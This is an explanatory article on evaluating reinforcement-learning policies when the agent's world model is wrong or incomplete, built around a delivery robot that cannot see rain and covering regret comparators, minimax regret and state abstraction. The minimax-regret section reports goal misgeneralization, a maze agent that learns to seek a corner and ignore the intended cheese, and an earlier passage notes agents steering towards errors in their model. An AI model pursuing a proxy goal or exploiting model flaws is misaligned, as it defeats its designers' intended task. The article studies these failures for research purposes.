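# Evaluating reinforcement-learning policies when the agent's world model is wrong or incomplete

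## Policies, world models and the ways a model can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from rewards how to act. At each step, the agent observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, trying to collect as much reward as it can over time. Many of these agents plan with a world model, a representation of how the environment they act in responds to their actions. World models are nearly always simplified. Some are plainly false, and some omit things that matter a great deal to the reward. This makes it hard to evaluate an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. A policy can do very well in the model but badly in the environment, and a policy that loses reward in the environment can still be the best one available to an agent with that model.

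### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not improve predictions of what comes next.

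A policy π gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. One run of the policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the run's return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor. The value of the policy is its expected return. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, which is 100 in this example. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

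For a policy that picks one definite action in each state, the value of starting in state s obeys a recursion, with the sum running over all possible next states s′:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

An agent that puts its own estimates of P and R into this formula gets the value the policy would have if its model were correct. A mistake about one transition also affects the estimated values of the states that lead to it. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value, averaged over starting states.

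The agent often cannot see the state. A maze robot's camera image of a door may match many places, each of which calls for a different action. Murphy calls this by its standard name, perceptual aliasing. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers such cases by adding the probability of each observation in each state. An agent that knows the POMDP can keep a belief state, a probability for every hidden state, and update it by Bayes' rule. This is enough in principle to act optimally, but the computation is infeasible for most sizable problems, so engineers instead use a short window of recent observations or a neural network with memory.

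Partial observation is a feature of the problem, so an agent can face it even with a correct model. The robot in the maze knows that there are different places but is unsure which one it is in.

### The delivery robot

Consider a robot that makes one delivery a day. It can go outdoors, or it can take a covered route that is slower but dry. It rains on 30% of days, independently from one day to the next, and anyone standing at the door when the robot leaves can see whether it is raining. The rewards are these:

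| Route | Dry day | Rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor | 10 | 0 |
| Covered | 6 | 6 |

The robot's model contains the two routes and the rewards they have brought in. It has no variable for rain.

This environment is a contextual bandit, a problem in which a context (here the weather) changes from one decision to the next but nothing the agent does affects it. Today's route makes no difference to tomorrow, so discounting plays no part and the value of a policy is its expected reward per day. In a textbook contextual bandit, the agent sees the context before it acts and can choose accordingly. The delivery robot can't do this because its model has no variable for the weather. To the robot, the outdoor route gives a reward of 10 on some days and 0 on others, at random.

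### Four faults

Estimation error, where the agent has the right kind of model but too little data, is the mildest fault. Suppose the robot's model did include rain, and five of the robot's first ten days in service were wet. It would estimate the chance of rain at 50%, and a few hundred more days would bring the estimate close to the true rate of 30%. Running longer only helps if the agent collects the relevant data. A robot that always takes the covered route never learns about the rewards outdoors.

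Misspecification is worse, because more data cannot remove it. A learning algorithm chooses from a class of candidate models, and the class is misspecified if no model in it matches the environment. If every model in the robot's class assigned the outdoor route one fixed reward, the best fit after ten years would be an average that the robot never receives on any day. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures misspecification by the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the environment that any model in the class can reach. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse predictor of the other. The measure averages over the states and actions that a particular policy visits, so a class that is nearly right for one policy can be badly wrong for another.

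The same problem arises when an agent learns values directly and its class of value functions does not include the true ones. For that case, *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) derives an upper bound on regret, the reward the agent loses compared with following a better policy. The bound includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes and is absent when the class contains the true functions. Because this is an upper bound, the agent may lose less.

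Decision theorists distinguish these two faults by what the person using the models believes about them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) reserves "ambiguity" for a decision maker who accepts that the truth lies somewhere in her set of models but does not know which model is true. Under misspecification, she uses the set without accepting that it contains the truth. The decision makers in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) have good reasons for the models they put forward, but "they are afraid that none of them is correct". An evaluator should check whether a given learning algorithm assumes that its set of models contains the truth, as most do.

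A partial model omits some of the environment's variables, states or actions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict the outcomes of only some state-action pairs and models that predict only some parts of the state. Omissions do not always make a model less useful. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an environment with a television playing static in the background. A model that omits the static predicts the camera's recording very badly but still gives every policy exactly the right value. In tabletop robotics tasks, Khetarpal and colleagues even found that partial models earned higher rewards than full ones, because the planner had fewer options to search through.

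Leaving a variable out of the model can also lead the agent to choose a bad plan. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The agent's model predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone and has no variable for the bear. But its training data came from a policy that could see the bear, and that mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. In those data, going to the forest and then hugging is associated with a reward close to 1, although the true average for that sequence is 0.25. If staying at home gives 0.6, the agent still goes to the forest, where even a policy that looks at the bear first averages only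 0.5.

More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Rezende and colleagues explain that the bear influenced both the action and the reward, but the model had no access to the bear or to anything that stood in for it. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder. If the old policy had hugged at random, the model would have been just as partial, but its estimate of 0.25 would have been correct. So whether a partial model misleads depends partly on who gathered the data. If the delivery robot learned from the records of a human courier who checked the sky before leaving, the outdoor route would appear to give a reward of 10 every time.

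An agent is unaware of an existing variable, state or action when no part of its model represents it. This applies to the agent as a whole, so a robot that chooses routes using a partial model without weather is still aware of rain if another component logs the weather. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and shows how it differs in behaviour from giving an event zero probability. An agent certain of dry weather ignores any prize that depends on rain but cares very much about prizes that depend on dry weather, while an agent unaware of rain ignores both.

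Under a popular definition in this literature, an agent is unaware of something if it does not know it and does not know that it does not know it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) objects that this definition also covers overconfident agents. Suppose a robot is wrongly sure that the day is dry. It does not know that the day is dry, because that is false, and it does not know that it lacks this knowledge. The definition therefore counts it as unaware, even though it has a belief about the weather. The objection seems right, and the distinction matters in practice, because the message "it is raining" contradicts what the overconfident robot believes but means nothing to a robot that is unaware of the weather.

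Innes and Lascarides (2019) apply the idea to reinforcement learning in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) had already described, in *MDPs with Unawareness*, agents that know only some of the states and actions of an underlying MDP. Innes and Lascarides distinguish the variables and actions that exist from those the agent knows about so far, and the agent records only the part of each experience that its known variables can express. Several things can then go wrong. The recorded states may not be Markov, so history matters even though the model assumes it does not. The best action may depend on the missing variable, as it does for the delivery robot. The best policy may also need an action the agent does not know about. In their medical example, a prescriber cannot ask whether a patient carries a newly discovered gene that makes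 a drug harmful, because the prescriber does not know about the gene until a senior pharmacologist overrules the prescription.

These faults can occur together. The delivery robot has a partial model and is unaware of rain, and in its first weeks its figures for the two routes will also contain estimation error.

### Why agents inside the world must simplify

Building a bigger model cannot eliminate these errors when the agent is part of its own environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that an exact model of such an environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the whole agent. The agent therefore has to use coarser descriptions, as people do when they think about tables and chairs rather than atoms.

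The standard theory of learning mostly assumes realizability, which means that the agent initially gives the true environment a nonzero probability. Without realizability, a Bayesian learner still has one useful guarantee. Its total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its set by at most log(1/p), where p is the prior probability it gave that hypothesis. But even the best hypothesis in the set may predict poorly, and the other guarantees no longer hold. Demski and Garrabrant note that the learner's beliefs may oscillate forever, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may fail to identify what causes what. They allow for a partial exception, an agent that knows the true laws and starting conditions of its world and lacks only the computing power to work out their consequences.

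*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of that hypothesis. It treats the agent as a finite machine running inside a world that can carry out any computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule. The agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of the part of the world that holds its internal state, so some patterns of behaviour are beyond it. A larger agent can do more, but the world that contains it is always larger. To the agent, the rest of the world is a partially observable process with infinitely many states.

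These arguments establish that a real agent's model will omit something, but not that the omission matters. A thermostat can regulate a house's temperature even though it is far simpler than the house. How much reward an agent loses because of what its model omits has to be measured.

### The evaluator's model and three questions

The evaluator also needs a model of the environment, or at least a richer description of it than the agent has. This is easy in Innes and Lascarides's set-up, because an expert knows the complete MDP and can compare the agent's returns with the best achievable. Schipper likewise orders descriptions of the world from poorer to richer and treats the richest as the objective one. Outside a constructed test, the richest description is only the best one the evaluator has. An evaluator whose records for the delivery robot include rain but not ice will miss any effect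 of ice on the rewards. Evaluators can easily confuse their own model with the agent's, which usually makes the agent look better than it is. If they score the robot using only the robot's own variables, they cannot discover that rain caused the problem.

With the two models kept apart, an evaluation can answer three questions:

1. How well does the policy do in the environment?
2. How well does it do given what the agent could represent?
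3. How well does the agent expect to do?

V(π, M) is the value of policy π in the environment M, and V(π, M̂) is its value in the agent's model M̂. The answer to the first question is V(π, M), and the answer to the third is V(π, M̂). Answering the second requires comparing V(π, M) with the value in M of the best policy that uses only the agent's variables and actions.

Dann and colleagues study the gap between V(π, M) and V(π, M̂), and they want simulators for which this gap is small for every policy. High average accuracy does not guarantee this, because a model can be right about 99% of transitions and wrong about a single crucial one. An agent that optimises hard inside the model will tend to find that transition and repeatedly steer towards it.

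A small gap doesn't prove that a policy is good either. Dann and colleagues note that two MDPs can have the same optimal value while the policies that achieve it have nothing in common. After enough days on the outdoor route, the delivery robot will predict its average reward accurately, but it will still earn 0 on every rainy day, when the covered route would have earned it 6.

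## Choosing a comparison policy and computing regret

A robot that always goes outdoors earns 7 a day on average. It could earn 1.8 more by checking the weather, but no robot that doesn't know about rain can earn more than 7. Its regret is therefore either 1.8 a day or zero, depending on the comparator, which is the policy against which the evaluator measures regret.

### Policy error and cumulative regret

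Innes and Lascarides measure a policy by its policy error, the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the agent's policy, averaged over starting states:

Err(π) = Σ P(s₀) [V*(s₀) − V_π(s₀)]

P(s₀) is the probability that an episode, one run of the task, begins in state s₀. V* and V_π are the values of the optimal policy and the agent's policy, both in the true environment. For the delivery robot, each day is an episode that starts either dry or rainy. The optimal policy goes outdoors on dry days and takes the covered route on rainy ones, which earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 on average. A robot that always takes the covered route earns 4 less than the optimal policy on dry days and the same on rainy days, so its policy error is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.

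This formula requires the evaluator to know the agent's policy. An observer who sees only the rewards can use the returns G of episodes t to t+k instead:

Err(t, t+k) = Σ P(s₀) V*(s₀) − (Gₜ + … + Gₜ₊ₖ) / k

Innes and Lascarides divide the sum by k, although it contains k + 1 returns. Over eleven days, this would make the covered-route robot appear to average 6.6 instead of 6, and its error would be 2.2. The discrepancy vanishes as k grows, but in a short test it is safer to divide by the actual number of episodes.

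The estimate converges to the policy error if every episode eventually ends and the agent keeps the same policy. Occasional random actions make episodes end in most MDPs. But an unaware agent may lack the action that ends the episode, so Innes and Lascarides also set a time limit when they use the estimate to decide whether an expert should give advice. The estimate is also noisy. The outdoor robot's daily reward has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so its average over 100 days will typically be off by almost 0.5.

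Cumulative regret adds up the losses over the whole course of learning. If the agent uses policy πₖ in episode k, its cumulative regret over T episodes is the following sum, with k running from 1 to T:

Regret(T) = Σ [V(π*, M) − V(πₖ, M)]

If the robot takes the covered route for 50 days and then starts checking the weather, its policy error falls to zero but its cumulative regret stays at 140. Policy error is the better measure for an agent that learns in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, and cumulative regret is better for one that learns on real deliveries.

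Theorists usually ask whether cumulative regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. An agent with sublinear regret can still keep making mistakes forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of an agent that chooses between an option worth 0 and an option worth 1, and picks the wrong one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This agent makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps.

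### What each comparator measures

| Policy | Reward per day | Regret against the optimal policy | Regret against the best rain-blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always covered | 6 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Always outdoors | 7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Outdoors when dry, covered when rainy | 8.8 | 0 | −1.8 |

Comparing each agent with the optimal policy in the true environment makes scores comparable across robots with different models, and shows how much reward a robot loses when its model leaves out rain. The evaluator must also decide what information the optimal policy may use. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, let it use everything the agent has observed. If the robot has a camera that shows the rain, the optimum is then 8.8, even if the robot's model does not use the image. Without such a sensor, the optimum is only 7, because past rewards do not help to predict today's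 weather. Innes and Lascarides measure policy error against a policy that uses the full state of the environment, so their comparison value is 8.8 with or without the camera.

The best policy the agent could represent is a fairer comparator for judging the learning algorithm. No robot without a variable for rain can average more than 7, so 1.8 of the covered-route robot's policy error comes from its model and only 1.0 from its choice of route. But a poorer model makes the test easier. A robot that didn't know about the outdoor route would have zero regret while earning 6 a day. Evaluators who report this regret should always report regret against the optimum alongside it.

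Dong and colleagues calculate how much these two comparators can differ. Their agent keeps a summary of its history and chooses actions using only that summary. They define distortion as the largest difference in an action's optimal value between two histories that the agent summarises identically. In some environments, the best policy based on the summary falls short of the optimum by at least the distortion, a gap that learning cannot close. The average regret of their learning algorithm eventually falls to at most four times the distortion.

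That guarantee can be very loose. For a delivery robot whose camera shows the rain but whose summary leaves it out, going outdoors is worth 10 more on a dry day than on a rainy one. The distortion is 10, so the bound is 40 a day, although even the worst possible policy loses only 4.6. Distortion does not depend on how often the confused situations occur or whether confusing them changes the best action.

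Evaluators can also use a fixed reference policy, such as the system already in service. Dong and colleagues compare against a reference because in a complex environment it may take forever to find out how good the optimal policy is. If the reference has long-run average reward λ, they define regret as the expected value of (λ − R₁) + … + (λ − R_T), where R₁ to R_T are the agent's rewards. Regret against a class of policies is regret against its best member. The class can be all policies whose averaging time, a measure of how long a policy's average reward takes to settle, is below some limit. With zero distortion, their agent eventually competes with policies whose averaging time grows as the fifth root of T, so it needs about 32 times as much experience to compete with policies whose averaging time is twice as long.

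The evaluator should score the reference policy on the situations its own actions lead to, not on those the agent's actions produced. Dong and colleagues illustrate why with a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per time step and always takes one step, while slow service is free but has only an even chance of finishing at each step. Long service times hurt the station's reputation, so fewer customers come. The best policy is to serve everyone fast, which earns $0.50 per step. Two simpler agents that started with slow service never switched, because they judged fast service by the business they already had or by the effect of using it occasionally. An evaluator would make much the same mistake by scoring fast service only on the customers who came under slow service.

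The reference can also be a human. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) compare their agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and need not be optimal. Regret against a suboptimal mentor can be negative. If the mentor is a courier who always takes the covered route, the outdoor robot has a regret of −1 per day, which does not measure how much the robot could still improve.

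### The agent's own forecast

The reward the agent expects under its own model, V(π, M̂), cannot replace a comparator, because the estimate can be correct even when the policy is poor. This can happen to the delivery robot, and Leike shows that it can happen to Bayesian agents in general. If the agent's prior gives the true environment some probability, its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth while it follows that policy. But the agent learns to predict only the parts of the environment that it sees, and it may never see the parts that would give more reward.

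Leike's most extreme example is an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Its prior makes it expect disaster if it departs from a policy that gets only every third bit right, so it always follows that policy. It earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

Forecasts can also be far too high. If the robot were trained on the records of the courier who checked the sky, it would forecast 10 a day outdoors but earn 7, even though its regret against the best policy that can't observe rain is zero.

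### Minimax regret

An evaluator often doesn't know which environment the agent will face. For each possible environment θ, the agent's regret is the value of the best policy for θ minus the value of the agent's policy in θ. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret over all possible environments is smallest.

Suppose the delivery robot may work in a dry city, where it rains on 10% of days, or a wet one, where it rains on 80%. It can't see the rain or tell which city it is in. If it goes outdoors every day, it loses an average of 0.6 a day in the dry city and 4.8 in the wet one, relative to a robot that checks the weather. If it always takes the covered route, it loses 3.6 in the dry city and 0.8 in the wet one. If it goes outdoors on a random 40% of days, it loses 2.4 in both cities, and no other random mix of the two routes has a smaller worst-case loss.

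If the robot maximised its worst-case reward instead, it would always take the covered route, which guarantees 6, and would lose 3.6 a day in the dry city. Minimax regret avoids this by subtracting the best achievable reward in each city, so a city where no policy can earn much does not dominate the decision.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used this objective for training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but acts as if it had a goal other than the intended one. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner during training. A mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese, but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

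They first prove that ordinary training can produce a policy that ignores the cheese. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If mazes with the cheese outside its usual location make up at most a fraction ε of the training set, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most ε on average, so training may settle on it. Minimax-regret training rules this out because an adversary picks the mazes where the policy loses most. A mouse that sees the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every maze, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε under any mix of mazes. If the agent cannot see everything, this bound grows by the regret that no single policy can avoid, which is 2.4 in the delivery robot's two-city example.

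The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, needed about 10% to succeed in two kinds of maze and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, every minimax-regret method already succeeded at 1%. The best of these methods, ACCEL, edits high-regret levels to produce similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact optimal return for each level, it succeeded in all three kinds of maze even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

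These results depend on estimating regret well. Outside such mazes, it is usually impossible to compute the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also estimated regret using the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level. In the hardest environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests were rare in the informative levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance, and the estimate underestimated its regret by a lot. The theory also assumes that training can reach the informative levels and that the reward there is correct.

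Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, link minimax regret to the accuracy of the world model. Their agent explores a range of environments without any reward, learns a single world model, and only later receives a task and plans for it inside the model. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the resulting policy's largest regret over all environments and tasks is at most

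4γ/(1−γ)² × (largest expected model error)

They measure model error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event. The expectation is over the states and actions visited by an exploration policy that seeks out the model's worst errors. The proof gives only a loose upper bound on regret, although their introduction describes minimising regret and minimising model error as equivalent. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies model error by 39,600. Since regret cannot exceed 100, the bound is informative only if model error is below about 0.0025. The proof also assumes that the model's internal state keeps everything needed to predict reward, so the bound does not cover losses that arise because the model cannot represent rain.

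Even a loose bound can suggest a good training method. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, WAKER, trains several versions of the model's dynamics, treats the disagreement between them as an estimate of model error, and collects more data in environments where this estimate is high. They couldn't calculate regret because they didn't know the optimal performance, so they ran each policy in 100 random environments and averaged the worst ten results. WAKER scored 0.71 on a block-sorting task, compared with 0.40 for sampling environments uniformly, and 818 on a walking task, compared with 749. It did better on nearly all the tasks, and its world models also had smaller errors in the worst cases. This is good evidence that WAKER makes agents more robust, but weaker evidence about regret, because a low score on steep terrain may reflect either a bad policy or a slope that no policy could climb.

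### Unknown optima and different scales

When the optimum is unknown, the evaluator can often find a lower bound on the regret. No policy the evaluator can run earns more on average than the optimal one, so if another policy beats the agent by an average of 1.0 a day, the agent's policy error is at least 1.0. The highest observed return is a less reliable benchmark. It can be lower than the optimal average, as in the mazes with keys and chests, or higher if rewards are random. For example, the delivery robot earns 10 on its best day, but no policy averages more than 8.8.

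Cumulative regret against the optimal policy also includes reward the agent loses while learning. Even an ideal learner would need some days to find out that the outdoor route is bad in the rain, while the optimal policy accounts for this from the first day. Comparing the agent with an ideal learner would be fairer, but Murphy notes that the optimal balance between exploring and exploiting is intractable to compute.

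Regrets from different tasks also need a common scale. Rigter and colleagues score block sorting between 0 and 1 and walking in the hundreds, so a plain average over tasks would measure little besides walking. A common remedy is to place each score between two reference agents. Innes and Lascarides, for instance, plot their learner between an agent that acts at random and one that knows the true optimal policy. The normalised score is

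(V(π) − V(random)) / (V(π*) − V(random))

A delivery robot that chooses its route by coin toss each morning earns 6.5. If we normalise earnings so that 6.5 becomes 0 and 8.8 becomes 1, the outdoor robot scores 0.5/2.3, or about 0.22, and the covered-route robot scores about −0.22, which is worse than chance. Replacing 8.8 with the rain-blind best of 7 changes these scores to 1 and −1, so normalising doesn't remove the need to choose a comparator. Normalising also magnifies noise when the two reference values are close together.

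Human performance is another common baseline. Leike reports that DQN, a program for playing video games, reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games. Such a percentage doesn't show how far the human was from the optimum.

Evaluators sometimes have to alter the task to get a usable comparison policy. Innes and Lascarides lowered the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 in one task, and in another they gave a small reward to final states that had previously earned nothing. Without these changes, the optimal policy might never have finished an episode. Their scores may therefore not be directly comparable with other results on the same benchmarks.

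### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In some environments, no learning algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Leike describes a pair of them. In the first, one action leads to a reward of 0 forever and the other to a reward of 1 forever. In the second, the two actions have swapped effects. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in until it has acted, and that first action fixes its reward forever. Whichever action it takes, its regret after m steps is m in one of the two environments. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected regret is m/2 in both, which is still linear in m.

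Sublinear regret becomes possible if the agent can recover from its mistakes. To define recoverability, Leike supposes that some policy acts for the first t − 1 steps and the optimal policy then takes over. The environment is recoverable if the value lost by starting with the first policy tends to zero as t grows, whatever that policy was. In a recoverable environment, an agent whose expected value converges to the optimum has sublinear regret if the discounting meets some mild conditions.

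The delivery robot's environment is recoverable because today's route has no effect on tomorrow. Recoverability is harder to satisfy when a mistake takes time to repair. With a constant discount factor, the effective horizon never grows, so a ten-step detour loses as large a share of the value in year five as on the first day. Leike therefore also considers discounting under which the agent looks further ahead as time passes.

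Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the agent with a better policy only from the states the agent reaches. Plaut and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the lasting loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the delivery robot drives into a canal on its first day and never earns anything again. It loses 8.8 a day compared with a robot that stayed on the road, but nothing compared with the best policy for a robot already in the canal.

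Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask its mentor for help, and the mentor then shows what they would do in the current state. They prove that both the cumulative regret against the mentor and the number of questions can grow sublinearly, even with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. The proof requires the agent to judge how similar a new state is to the states it already knows, so that it can ask in unfamiliar ones. An agent with a partial model may misjudge this similarity. For example, a robot whose model leaves out rain would treat the first rainy day as familiar and not ask for help.

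The bound on average regret can also shrink slowly. If a state has n dimensions, the bound on total regret after T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten dimensions, and ignoring constants, a million steps would only cut the bound on average regret roughly in half.

### Agents that never finish learning

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) reject the fixed optimal policy as a comparator for agents that are supposed to keep learning. If such a policy existed, the agent could find it and stop learning. They also doubt that anyone can estimate an expected return in the real world, because this requires restarting from the same state many times and the world, unlike a video game, cannot be reset to an earlier state.

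They propose to ask whether the agent would have done better, in the situations it actually met, by systematically changing its policy. They call such a change a deviation. After each history hₜ, the evaluator compares the expected discounted return over the next H steps with and without the deviation, and averages the difference over time:

Deviation regret = (1/T) Σ (E[return with the deviation | hₜ] − E[return without it | hₜ])

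An agent is "hindsight rational" for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them tends to zero. The simplest deviations replace the agent's behavior with one fixed policy. The evaluator can estimate the result of such a replacement from the agent's own records, as long as the agent acts randomly enough to sometimes try the alternative actions.

For the covered-route robot, the deviation "always go outdoors" has a regret of 1.0 if each return covers a single day. Deviation regret doesn't include the 1.8 that the robot loses by not knowing about rain, because the deviations use only the agent's own representation of its situation. It therefore tests whether an agent adapts well with the model it has, and an evaluator needs another measure to find out how much return the agent loses because of the model's flaws.

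Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure cannot rank agents, because agents meet different situations and each agent's regret refers only to its own. They accept that leaderboards may still have to use expected return. Their measure also gives a robot in a canal an average deviation regret that tends to zero, because no deviation can improve its position. Plaut and colleagues object to this kind of result.

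## Projecting observations onto the agent's model

The covered-route robot has only two routes and one missing variable, so it was easy to tell how much of its policy error came from its model and how much from its choice of route. In a larger problem, the evaluator needs a systematic way to translate real situations into the agent's terms and then score the resulting policy in the real environment.

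### The procedure

The evaluator begins with records that give the value of every variable they know about, including variables the agent's model lacks. There are then four steps:

1. List the variables and actions in the agent's model. Call the set of variables X.
2. Project every recorded state onto X. Innes and Lascarides write s[X] for the values that state s gives to the variables in X. A recorded transition ⟨s, a, s′, r⟩ from state s to state s′, with action a and reward r, becomes ⟨s[X], a, s′[X], r⟩.
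3. Estimate an abstract model by counting. The probability of moving from projected state x to x′ after action a is the share of such transitions among all the times the agent took a in x. The reward estimate is the average over the same occasions.
4. Find the best policy in the abstract model and lift it back to the environment. In each real state s, the lifted policy takes whatever action the abstract policy takes in s[X].

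The evaluator can now run the lifted policy, or calculate its value, in the real environment. An evaluator who already has the agent's policy can skip the planning and lift that policy.

Suppose the delivery robot's model has a variable for location but none for weather. The real states "at the depot, dry" and "at the depot, raining" both project to "at the depot". A record of a wet trip becomes "at the depot, outdoor route, reward 0", which omits the rain that explains the reward. In Innes and Lascarides's setting, reward is a fixed function of the state, so two different rewards in the same projected state would prove that a variable is missing. The delivery robot can't draw that conclusion because it allows for random rewards.

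If the records contain an action that the agent doesn't have, the evaluator has to drop the transitions that use it, which can distort the remaining data. For example, if a courier took a tram whenever it rained hard, dropping the tram transitions would also remove the data on heavy rain.

Researchers call the map from real states to projected ones a state abstraction and usually write it φ, so here φ(s) = s[X]. An abstraction can also round a position to the nearest metre or, as in Dong and colleagues' agent, reduce a whole history to a short summary.

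### Estimates depend on the mix of hidden states

Each entry in the abstract model is an average over the real states that the projection merges. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give each real state s a weight ω(s), with the weights in each merged group adding up to 1. The abstract rewards and transition probabilities are then

R̄(x, a) = Σ ω(s) R(s, a)

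P̄(x′ | x, a) = Σ ω(s) Pr(x′ | s, a)

where the sums run over the states s that project to x, and Pr(x′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state projects to x′.

In theory the weights can be anything, but an agent that learns by counting gets them from its data. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that each hidden state's weight is the share of the samples that came from it. If it rained on 30% of the days in the delivery robot's data, its estimate for the outdoor route is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and it goes outdoors. If the data came from a season with 60% rain, the estimate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the robot takes the covered route, which is worth 6 in any weather. When rain returns to its normal 30% of days, the robot earns 6 a day instead of the 7 it would average outdoors.

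More data from the wet season would only make the robot more certain of its choice, and its forecast of 6 a day would still be correct. But an evaluator who knows which days were wet can correct the estimate by reweighting. Dry days make up 40% of the data and should make up 70%, so each dry day gets a weight of 1.75 and each rainy day a weight of 0.5. This brings the estimate for the outdoor route back to 7.

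The weights can also differ between actions, which Starre and colleagues' definition allows. If whoever collected the data went outdoors mainly on dry days, the outdoor estimate is too high while the covered estimate is still correct. This is why the estimate from the courier's records was 10 a day. A related problem arises when the distribution of starting states differs between training and testing. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the value lost when an abstract policy that is optimal for the training distribution is used on a different one.

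In most sequential problems, the agent's actions help determine which hidden states it visits. Changing the policy therefore changes the weights, so there may be no single abstract model that is right for every policy. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) point out in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that an agent doesn't know the weights and so can't compute the abstract model, even if it knows the reward of every real state.

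### Aliasing and the Markov property

Aliasing, where different real states project to the same state in the agent's model, affects advice as well as planning. In Innes and Lascarides's set-up, an expert sometimes tells the agent that another action would have been better. Suppose the expert sees the delivery robot set off into the rain and wants to recommend the covered route. Translated into the robot's variables, the advice becomes "at the depot, the covered route is better", which is false on dry days. Spelling out every relevant variable could overwhelm the agent, so the expert says only that the covered route would have been better in the last step. The agent can then safely infer that the covered route is better in some real state that its model can't distinguish from the one it was in.

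Projection can also destroy the Markov property. Suppose the weather tends to persist, with an 86% chance of rain after a rainy day and 6% after a dry one. It still rains on 30% of days overall. The outdoor route is worth 9.4 on average today if the robot earned 10 outdoors yesterday, but only 1.4 if it earned 0. The robot's model has a single state at the depot, so it predicts 7 in both cases. An evaluator can test for this problem by checking whether earlier observations improve predictions based on the current projected state and action.

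Persistent weather also makes the estimates less reliable. The average reward over 100 outdoor days is typically off by about 1.3 instead of almost 0.5, because 100 days in a few long spells carry about as much information as 12 independent days. The true difference between the two routes is only 1.0, so the robot could easily pick the wrong one.

Starre and colleagues show that such dependence between samples invalidates most of the standard guarantees for agents that learn a model, because the proofs assume independent samples. They fix the proofs with martingale inequalities, which allow each sample to depend on earlier ones, and so extend R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by assuming the best about unfamiliar actions, to agents that see only projected states. The new result guarantees that the estimates approach the average under the weights in the data, but not that estimates a robot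 learned in a wet season will hold in other seasons.

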